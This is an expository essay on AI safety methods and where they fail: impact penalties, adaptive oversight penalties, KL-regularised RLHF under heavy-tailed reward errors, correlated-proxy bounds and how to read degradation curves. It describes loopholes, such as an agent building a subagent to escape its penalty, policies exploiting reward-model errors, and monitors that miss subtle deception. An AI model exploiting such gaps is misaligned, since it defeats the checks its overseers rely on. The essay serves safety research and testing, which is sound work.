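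Stepwise inaction can also remove the incentive for good behaviour along with bad. Suppose a robot leaves the house to go shopping, and wind through the open door would knock over a vase. If the penalty is calculated by simulating later events, the robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty, so the robot has no incentive to close it. Offsetting is desirable here but was undesirable in the conveyor belt example, and no baseline that Lindner and colleagues examined distinguishes the two cases.

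They also worry about chaotic worlds, where any small action eventually changes everything. A strong penalty would stop the agent from acting, and a weak one might not prevent serious harm. The SafeLife results are some evidence against the strongest form of this worry, since the Game of Life is chaotic and the agents still completed tasks with fewer side effects. But their penalty measured changes in one learned goal, so it can leave out most of the chaos. A penalty that compared every cell would probably do worse.

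A deviation measure may also fail to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste, whether the waste is toxic or just oxygen. Suppose that running the plant earns 10, the penalty per kilogram is λ, and the plant can use a process that produces 2 kg of toxic waste or one that produces 5 kg of oxygen. The toxic process scores 10 − 2λ and the harmless one 10 − 5λ. The plant therefore chooses the toxic process for any λ between 0 and 5 and shuts down above 5, so no positive λ makes it choose the harmless process.

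This also undermines the common advice to start with a large λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful. In the plant, the first useful thing the agent did would be to run the toxic process. Lindner and colleagues warn that even where a good range of λ values exists, it may be so narrow that the designer misses it and goes directly from an idle agent to an unsafe one.

Krakovna said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human values. The success of random auxiliary goals is weak evidence against this, because the tests mostly counted damage that also makes many other goals harder, such as wedging a box in a corner. A harder test would include harm that leaves the agent's options unchanged.

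### An agent that builds a helper

These penalties also assume that the agent affects the world through its own actions. Stuart Armstrong challenges this in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Suppose the agent builds a *subagent*, a second machine that pursues the same task, and does nothing itself from then on. Stepwise inaction compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing. These are now the same, so the penalty is zero however much the subagent changes the world.

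Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted is safer in this respect. If the deviation measure also depends on the state of the world and not on the agent's abilities, the penalty covers the subagent's changes like any others.

A commenter replies that simulating later events solves much of the problem, because the penalty for building the subagent then includes what the subagent later does. This works only if the auxiliary goals depend on the subagent's effects. A goal that rewards the agent only for pressing a button itself would not count a press by the subagent. The designer could add a goal that rewards reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

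Armstrong answers that the penalty for building the subagent must be larger than the penalty for doing the task safely. Designers will choose a penalty weight that allows some useful behaviour, and a subagent with fine control over its effects might be the least penalised way to get the reward. The reply concedes that the comparison between the two penalties matters.

Nobody in this exchange ran an experiment on a trained agent, so it remains unclear how easily a trained agent would find the loophole. The standard gridworlds couldn't show this, because they contain nothing to build a subagent from. A tester could add parts for one and measure how often agents assemble them as λ rises. For a software agent, building a subagent may only require starting another program.

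### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, remove the need to guess λ. Their agent gives each possible action a score U, and several overseers, which can be weaker models, score the actions too. The penalty Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, and then λ changes:

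new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target for its long-run average, and η is the step size. A loss makes the agent more cautious and a safe step makes it slightly less so, much as adaptive conformal inference changes the size of its prediction sets. If Λ is a weight at which the baseline action always wins, then after n steps

average loss ≤ α + ((Λ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The proof resembles the one for adaptive conformal inference. Once λ reaches Λ, the agent takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, so λ can never exceed Λ by more than one step of size η.

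This bound also holds for any sequence of situations but is weak over short runs. With λ₀ = 0, Λ = 1, η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. Overman and Bayati construct a case in which the agent causes a loss at every step until λ has risen enough to prevent it. With the settings above, the agent causes 11 losses in a row.

The update as printed also lets λ fall below zero, which rewards the agent for departing from the baseline. After 1,000 steps without a loss, λ would be −5, and it would take 53 consecutive losses to bring it back to zero. Keeping λ at or above zero prevents this without weakening the bound.

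The theorem assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the baseline action is always available and never causes a loss;
- the overseers' scores for every other action differ from those for the baseline;
- the agent learns each loss immediately and exactly.

Overman and Bayati prove how the bound changes when some of these conditions weaken. If the recorded losses contain random errors that average zero and have a typical size of at most σ, the bound after n steps grows by σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) and holds with probability 1 − δ. For σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this adds 3.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.2 after 10,000. If losses arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/n, so a delay of 50 steps adds 5 points after 1,000 steps and 0.5 after 10,000. Both effects vanish in the long run, but errors biased in one direction can permanently raise the bound by as much as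 their maximum size.

Errors by the overseers have a less gradual effect. Suppose harmful actions beat the baseline by at most 5 in U, and accurate overseers would penalize each by at least 2. A weight of 2.5 is then enough to block them all. If the overseers' errors total 0.5, they can reduce the penalty by 1, which doubles the required weight to 5. A total of 0.9 raises the required weight to 25, and at a total of 1 there may be no weight that works, because a harmful action can look identical to the baseline.

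### An unsafe baseline and losses nobody records

Suppose the baseline action itself causes a loss at rate p. The unrestricted agent causes losses 20% of the time, and the target is 5%. For simplicity, assume the agent is always either unrestricted or taking the baseline action.

| Baseline's loss rate p | Long-run share of time unrestricted | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 5% |
| 2% | 17% | 5% |
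| 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |

When p is below 5%, the method still meets its target, but the agent has less freedom to act. When p is above 5%, even full caution produces too many losses, so λ rises without limit. The agent ends up taking only the baseline action, and its long-run loss tends to p. Harm therefore increases gradually as p passes 5%, with no jump. This assumes no setting of λ is safer than the baseline. If one were, λ might settle at that value instead.

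When some losses go unrecorded, the method controls only the recorded average, as SAFE-BOCP does with a faulty sensor. If a random share m of losses is missed, the limit on the true average rises from α to α/(1 − m). With a target of 5%, the limit becomes 5.6% when 10% of losses are missed, 10% when half are, and 20% when three quarters are, at which point the agent in the example is never restricted. Overman and Bayati's general bound for errors biased in one direction gives no information here, because a missed loss is an error of size 1.

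Random misses are less serious than systematic ones. If the judge never detects one kind of harm, such as subtle deception, the method sets no limit on it. False alarms make the agent useless. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of baseline actions, λ keeps rising and the agent takes only baseline actions, even though its true loss is zero.

### Text games with a baseline that can't fail

Overman and Bayati tested their method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark whose games offer choices such as lying or stealing. They averaged each result over ten runs of 100 steps.

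| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline action only | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The rates are close to their targets, and in the first game a 15% target did not reduce the reward. But the method pulls the recorded average towards the target whether or not the records are right, so these figures are weak evidence about its assumptions.

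The baseline was safe by definition. At each step, a language model counted the ethical violations in each available action, and the baseline was the action with the fewest. The loss was the number of violations above that minimum, so the baseline always scored zero, even when every choice was harmful. This avoids blaming the agent for unavoidable harm, but the experiment couldn't reveal an unsafe baseline. It also couldn't reveal losses that the model missed if the reported rates came from the same counts. Counting all violations, not only those above the minimum, and scoring the agent with the benchmark's human annotations would test for both problems.

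The experiment departs from the theorem in one respect, because its loss is a count over 13 kinds of violation and can exceed 1. Allowing losses up to 13 replaces the +1 in the bound with +13, which matters over 100 steps but not in the long run.

A smaller experiment in the same paper seems to break the safe-baseline assumption unintentionally. An agent crosses a grid where animals appear more often in summer than in winter, and it causes a loss whenever it ends a step in a cell with animals. The baseline action is to stay put, but animals can appear in the agent's own cell, so waiting can cause a loss too. In one summer comparison, an agent with a fixed λ waited for up to 24 steps in a row and did more harm than the adjusting agent, which waited for at most 14.

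Over the full runs, the adjusting agent had a loss rate of 22.9% against a target of 22.5%. It earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed λ with about the same loss rate. The calculation predicts that the agent will meet the target if waiting causes a loss less than 22.5% of the time, but Overman and Bayati don't report how often waiting causes a loss. A tester could measure this by making the agent wait throughout, then lower the target below the measured rate and see whether the agent's loss rate stops falling.

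## Keeping a model close to its starting point when reward errors are extreme

Side-effect penalties compare the world with what a default action would have produced. Developers of language models often use a different reference point, the model's behaviour before training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Developers then train the language model to get higher scores. Because the scores are partly wrong, developers subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the model departs from its starting version.

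### What the penalty charges for

Training maximises

average observed reward − β × KL

where β is the weight of the penalty and KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures the departure. If the starting model gives output y with probability π₀(y) and the new model gives it with probability π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all outputs and is measured in nats. A model that gave only the best-scoring 1% of its original answers, as a quantiliser might, would be ln 100, or about 4.6, nats from its starting point.

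The penalty is meant to keep the model where its reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it can do so depends on how large the reward errors get. They write the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and study the *tail* of the error, meaning the chance of very large values. A tail is *heavy* if this chance shrinks more slowly than every exponential, and *light* otherwise. For example, a normal distribution has light tails, while a distribution in which the chance of a value above r is r⁻² has a heavy tail.

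They prove two contrasting results:

- If the error makes the observed reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an average observed reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies ends up no higher than at the start. This result doesn't need the error to be independent of the true reward.
- If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

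The numbered statement of the second theorem omits the independence condition, which the paper gives elsewhere, including in its introduction. A tester who reads only that statement would miss the condition most likely to fail.

The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(U/β), then rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the second part has no effect on the distribution of V, so the model improves as if it had trained on the true reward, though with a larger KL divergence from its starting point. For example, if V and X are normal with variances of 1 and 4, setting β to 0.5 raises the average true reward by 2 with a KL divergence of 10 nats, and setting β to 0.1 raises it by 10 with a KL divergence of 250 nats.

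### A thousand points of reward for 0.02 nats

The KL needed to raise the average reward depends heavily on the tail of the reward distribution. Suppose training gives a total probability of 0.001 to outputs with a reward of at least one million, which raises the average reward by at least about 1,000. If the chance of a reward above r was r⁻² before training, these outputs started with a probability of 10⁻¹². They contribute 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.021 nats, to the KL, and the slight drop in the probability of all other outputs brings the total to 0.020. If the chance was e⁻ʳ instead, these outputs started with a probability of e^(−1,000,000), and the same change produces a KL of about 1,000 nats.

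| Outputs with a reward of at least | New probability | Cost if the tail is r⁻² | Cost if the tail is e⁻ʳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 10% | 1.5 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 1,000 nats |

In each row, the average rises by at least about 1,000. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the starting model falls towards zero as the chosen outputs become rarer and more extreme. With the light tail, raising the average by 1,000 requires a KL divergence of at least about 993 nats.

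The model in the second row would behave almost normally in 999 answers out of 1,000, so its users would see almost no improvement from training. The extreme outputs, if bad enough, could also harm them. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real training may well produce a different policy.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and they give an example of how little dependence between true reward and error is needed to cause a problem. The true reward is normal with a variance of 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But outputs with a very high observed reward are nearly all mediocre ones with a large error. Kwa and colleagues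 say the average true reward approaches 0 as observed reward rises. Direct calculation gives 1, because mediocre outputs with a true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same observed reward. With either limit, selecting harder for observed reward eventually stops helping.

Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that too much optimisation against small reward models reduced the true reward. Dependence could explain this result, which is otherwise puzzling because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed.

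Dependence between the error and the true goal can do damage gradually. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When someone selects for high observed reward, each extra point adds an average of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of the true goal. With a = 1 and b = 4, this is 0.2 when the goal and error are uncorrelated, 0.125 at a correlation of −0.25, zero at −0.5, and −0.25 at −0.75. Their theorem excludes the harmful cases by assuming that the goal varies more than the error does. That assumption is a good one to test, because a tester can increase the error's variance or make its correlation with the goal more negative in small steps.

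They also construct a heavy-tailed error whose largest values occur when the goal is near its minimum. Selecting for observed reward then drives the goal towards that minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So a tester can't predict the harm from the weight of the tail without also knowing how the error relates to the goal.

### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

To find out which result applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama text. Starling's scores on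 random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2, and the Llama model's log-probability of writing it was −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would move the model 13.35 nats of KL divergence from its starting point and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a model could instead make every answer as high-scoring as the top 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary answers.

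This is reasonable evidence that these two models lack the theorem's enormous rewards that can be reached with little change from the starting model. But the evidence is about the observed reward, and the theorem's light-tailed case requires light-tailed errors. A heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel out and make the observed reward look light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

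A finite sample can't settle the question, because outputs in the tail are the ones it is least likely to contain. Suppose one output in a million has a reward of 1,000 and the rest look normal. A sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of including one of them. Training could raise their share to 10% with a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats from the starting model, adding about 100 to the average reward. Even when extreme values do turn up, the tail may be hard to classify. Heyde and Kou report in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions* that popular methods have surprising difficulty distinguishing exponential tails from power-law tails such as r⁻².

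Testers should therefore measure the tail again during training, on outputs from the current model, and run searches like the one for Starling. They can also make the tail heavy on purpose.

### Where to put a cap

A language model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem's unlimited gain appears only in a limit. In practice, the height of the maximum matters, and developers can lower it by capping the reward. With a tail of r⁻² and a budget of 0.02 nats, the largest possible gain in average reward is about 0.3 if the cap is 10, about 3 if the cap is 1,000, and about 1,000 if the cap is one million. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) shows something similar for sums of random values, which can behave as if the tail were heavy or light, depending on how severely it is cut off.

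A low cap on reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed. If developers clip its profits and losses, the agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

If developers limit the effect of the average reward instead of each output's reward, a heavy tail still lets the model approach that limit with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. The best policies under this objective then stay close to the starting model and gain almost nothing in true reward.

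Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that used rule-based rewards and succeeded without it. The paper describes the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward.

### Distances that react to rare outputs

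A model can exploit extreme reward errors while KL stays small, because KL averages the logarithm of π/π₀, the factor by which an output has become more likely. The *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) averages the factor itself and subtracts 1. In the second row of the table, the extreme outputs became a billion times more likely. The logarithm of a billion is only 20.7, so KL was 0.02, while χ² was about one million.

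*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in a variant of direct preference optimisation. If rewards lie between 0 and R, an optimal policy under a KL penalty can make an output up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. Under the paper's penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. The paper's guarantee assumes bounded rewards, a particular model of how people choose between answers, and a class of policies that includes the optimal one. It covers errors caused by too little data. If people systematically prefer the wrong answers, more data won't help and the guarantee doesn't extend to the true goal.

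A penalty on the χ² divergence can also fail. The gain in average reward is at most the reward's standard deviation times √χ², which sets no limit if the standard deviation is infinite. For example, if the probability of a reward above r is r^(−1.5), raising the average by 1,000 through outputs with rewards of at least a million requires a χ² of about 1,000. The required χ² falls to about 1 if the outputs have rewards of at least 10¹², and to about 0.001 at 10¹⁸. The new penalty therefore fails in the same way as the old one, but only when the tail is heavier.

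*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses *Rényi divergence*, a family of distances with an adjustable order α. This divergence approaches KL as α falls to 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) when α is 2. The paper's theorem assumes that, for some K and θ, the chance of a reward differing by more than t from its average under the starting model is at most 2 × exp(−(t/K)^θ). This allows heavy tails, where θ is below 1, but excludes power laws such as r⁻², which are heavier than the bound permits for any θ. The theorem limits only the observed reward, so it can rule out runaway scores but doesn't show that the true reward improves.

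They tested the method on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, which they made by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. At the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. As a substitute for the true reward, they used scores from a stronger reward model that was never used in training. With the KL penalty and stretched rewards, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off.

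The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where a model learned to write strings of tokens that exploited flaws in a reward model, so the heavy tail arose without any stretching.

These experiments directly test the assumption that matters, and the collapse under KL is what we would expect from the theory. The comparison between penalties is less clear because every run used a penalty weight of 1. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so a higher order also meant a stronger penalty. Running KL with a larger weight would show how much of the benefit came from the choice of divergence.

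### Assuming a correlation instead

Another approach makes no assumption about tails. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the observed and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the situations and actions that a starting policy produces. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. If the new policy raises the average observed reward by g standard deviations, then the true reward rises, in its own standard deviations, by at least

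(g − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action. The bound requires that the new policy never does anything the starting policy would never do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and get a tighter bound:

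ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

The table shows both bounds for g = 1 and χ² = 1.5.

| Actual correlation | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| 0.6 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.56 | −0.37 |

Developers who believed the correlation was 0.8 when it was really 0.5 would lose their guarantee of improvement, but the worst case would be only slightly worse than the starting policy, because it declines gradually as the correlation falls. Both bounds reach zero at the same correlation, about 0.58, so the tighter one doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

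Breaking the other condition is much more dangerous. If the new policy spends 0.1% of its time in situations that the starting policy never reached, the correlation places no limit on the true reward there. A true reward of −1,000 standard deviations in those situations would lower the average by 1 standard deviation.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. In one, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its observed reward puts too much weight on saving money. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for this task and for a language model.

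| Penalty | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | Same as KL on actions |
| χ² on situations and actions | −47.6 | Same as χ² on actions |

In the insulin task, nearly all the benefit came from comparing situations as well as actions. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions but can move a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Switching from KL to χ² made little difference in either task. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by the true reward it produced, which developers couldn't do in practice.

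Liu and colleagues tested policies outside their training conditions by training each one for a single correlation, then scoring it at several others on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards each. In simulated traffic and pandemic tasks, policies trained against the worst case earned higher average rewards, with less variation, than those of Laidlaw and colleagues over a wide range of correlations. A version that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features did worse when scored on features absent from training.

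The χ² penalty relies on a neural network that estimates how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the starting policy does. Liu and colleagues also found that this network had too little training in the original program, and the policy entered situations that the starting policy never visited. Training the network more greatly reduced these visits. But when they calculated worst-case rewards, they left out any runs that included such situations and reported their frequency separately. The worst-case figures therefore omit the cases where the guarantee fails. They found no such situations in the pandemic and insulin tasks, though they note that the network may have failed to detect them.

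All of these methods also assume that the starting policy is a safe reference. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this assumption for language models, which start out as predictors of human text. They prove that if the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, staying close to it in KL doesn't reliably control an advanced agent. They found some supporting evidence when they fine-tuned a language model, but judged the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure. A tester could look for that failure by training successively stronger models at the same KL limit and checking whether their true reward starts to fall.

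## Telling gradual decline from sudden failure

The shape of a degradation curve shows how much warning people will get before a method fails. But a few test points usually fit several shapes, and averaging, the choice of score and short runs can each make one shape look like another.

### Jumps, bends and steep rises

Suppose a tester measures harm at violation sizes of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% and gets 2, 3, 5, 40 and 42. Harm rises a lot between 20% and 30%, but these five points can't show whether it rises gradually or jumps. The first two rows below both match these points and differ only in the extra tests between 20% and 30%.

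| Violation size | 0% | 10% | 20% | 22% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Steep rise | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 33 | 40 | 42 |
| Bend | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 45 |

At a jump, a tiny increase in the violation of an assumption causes all the harm at once. In a steep rise, harm passes through every value in between, so a monitor has some chance of catching it partway. At a bend, harm starts to grow faster but doesn't jump.

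No finite set of tests can prove a jump, because a very steep rise might fit between the two closest test points. Reporting the width of the rise is therefore more honest than claiming a jump. In the first row, most of the harm appears within 2 percentage points, and five more tests, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, would narrow this to 0.06 points. A curve can also be infinitely steep at one point without jumping, like the curve of impact speed for the car with slightly weak brakes.

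A reasonable procedure for reading a curve is:

1. Plot every run separately before calculating any average.
2. Add test points where the slope changes, with several runs at each.
3. Fit a smooth curve, two straight lines that meet, and two flat levels with a step between them. Compare how well each predicts points left out of the fit.
4. Repeat the exercise with a second measure of harm, preferably one that can change by small amounts.

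The left-out points matter because a more flexible curve nearly always matches the points it was fitted to more closely. They should lie close to the change, since the candidates hardly differ elsewhere. If the tester leaves out the results at 24% and 26%, a step at 25% misses them by about 2 units each in the first row, while a straight ramp from 22% to 28% misses by about 11. In the second row, the ramp is exact and the step misses by 12 to 14. A smooth S-shaped curve can be steep enough to look like a step, so the fitted width is more informative than which type of curve fits best.

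### One hundred sudden failures and a straight line

Average harm can rise gradually even when a method fails suddenly in every environment. Suppose a method is tested in 100 environments, and in each one harm jumps from 0 to 1 at a particular violation size. These sizes are spread evenly: 0.01 for the first environment, 0.02 for the second, and so on up to 1. At a violation size of 0.3, the method has failed in 30 environments, so average harm is 0.3. At 0.7, it is 0.7. The average rises in a straight line, although harm in any single environment is always either 0 or 1.

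A method whose harm rose in proportion to the violation in every environment would give the same average as the method that fails suddenly, but the individual results would distinguish them. At a violation size of 0.5, the method that fails suddenly has 50 results at 0 and 50 at 1, while the gradual one has 100 results at 0.5.

Random seeds can have the same effect within one environment. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small language-model networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the results split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. As networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but average accuracy rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. On a counting task, some seeds produced a jump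 and others nearly a straight line.

Zhao and colleagues varied network size rather than the degree to which an assumption was violated, but the same statistical problem arises. Suppose half of all runs fail at both 20% and 22% violation. A tester who does one run at each level has a 25% chance of seeing a success followed by a failure, which looks like a jump even though the failure rate hasn't changed. It therefore helps to also plot the share of runs that fail and the average harm among those that do. Average harm across all runs can rise because more runs fail or because the failures get worse, and these call for different remedies.

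### When the score creates the jump

Scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. Much of the work on this concerns "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined as abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of score.

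They assume that token errors are independent, so a language model that gets each token right with probability p gets all L tokens right with probability about p^L. By the same formula, an agent that handles each of 20 steps safely 99% of the time completes 82% of tasks without a safety mistake. At 95% per step, it completes 36%, and at 90% only 12%.

A pass mark, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a threshold on a continuous score, has a similar effect. Suppose steps are independent and a run fails if more than 10 of its 100 steps are harmful.

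| Chance that a step is harmful | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 15% | 90% |
| 20% | 99% |

Harm per step grows evenly, but the failure rate shoots up around the pass mark.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the right one. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also created a jump in the results of image-compression networks, which had improved smoothly with size, by counting only the images reconstructed to within a chosen error.

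Small test sets can also make a gradual change look sudden. The smaller GPT-3 models seemed unable to do arithmetic until tests with more questions showed that they did better than chance. In a safety test, true failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% would typically produce 0, 0, 1 and 10 failures in 100 runs, which hides the early part of the rise.

Searching many curves for jumps will also find some by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's total of about a million is too high). A tester who tries many violations and many measures of harm faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and should check whether any jump recurs in fresh runs.

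Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that all jumps are artefacts, and later work has found some that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored multiple-choice exams by the probability given to the right answer. Models still began to improve only once their training loss fell below a certain value, although this may be a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence. They retrained 80 copies of a small Qwen model, each with its final layers reset at random, and the results still formed two clusters when measured by a continuous loss.

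*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relies on several measures, such as word length and vocabulary, shifting at the same time. This is why the procedure includes its fourth step, though measures calculated from the same outputs are not independent evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the debate and concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

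### The breakdown point

For simple estimators, statisticians can calculate where the curve ends, which is called the *breakdown point*. It is the largest share of the data that can be replaced by arbitrary values while the estimate stays within some limit.

The numbers from 1 to 11 have a mean and median of 6. If someone replaces the 11 with a million, the mean becomes about 90,914, but the median is still 6. The mean's breakdown point is 0 because one bad value can move it without limit. The median withstands 5 bad values out of 11, or 500 out of 1,001.

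The median's breakdown point is about as high as possible. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) proves that if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate, the estimator cannot withstand half the data being bad. For example, if 50 values are near zero and 50 are near a million, either half might be the genuine one, so an estimator that withstood 50 bad values would have to stay close to both zero and a million.

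Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the median's whole worst-case curve for large samples. If a share ε of the data is bad and the rest follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the median can be wrong by at most

Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number falls below with probability p. The last column below shows the forecast from extending the curve's initial slope in a straight line.

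| Bad data | Largest error of the median | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |
| 50% | No limit | 0.63 |

So the median declines gradually at first and fails completely at 50%, and neither "graceful" nor "brittle" fully describes it. Loh reproduces a rule of thumb that a straight-line forecast is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. Here the forecast is 13% too low at a quarter and 27% too low at half. The rule comes from simple estimators, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a learning agent, so it is risky to test up to a violation of 10% and extend the line.

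A high breakdown point doesn't make an estimator good, since one that ignores the data and always returns 6 never breaks down. The statistician Peter Huber says in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002) that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

### Sixty-eight estimators in forty situations

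Huber took part in an early large test of methods outside their assumptions. In 1970 and 1971, a group at Princeton that also included John Tukey compared some 68 ways of estimating the centre of a distribution in about 40 situations, each combining a sample size with a distribution of errors. They published the results in *Robust Estimates of Location* (Andrews, Hampel and colleagues, 1972). The classical argument for the mean assumes normal errors. Tukey wanted compromise estimators that would do well all the way from normal errors to very heavy tails, and judging these requires the whole curve of performance against tail weight.

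Even experts disagreed about which violations to test. Huber recalls having to persuade Tukey to include one moderately heavy-tailed distribution, which Tukey considered so close to normal that it would waste a slot. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber the same distribution was too heavy-tailed to be of practical interest.

The group also found that random variation in the simulations was larger than the differences between estimators. Tukey solved this by generating each error as a normally distributed number divided by a second, independent number. The people running the simulation could use both numbers to compare estimators more precisely, while the estimators were given only the result. Anyone who tests a safety method in a toy environment can do the same. The study also had gaps, and in 1972 Huber and two colleagues ran a follow-up that added, among other things, the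 common practice of rejecting outliers and then taking the mean.

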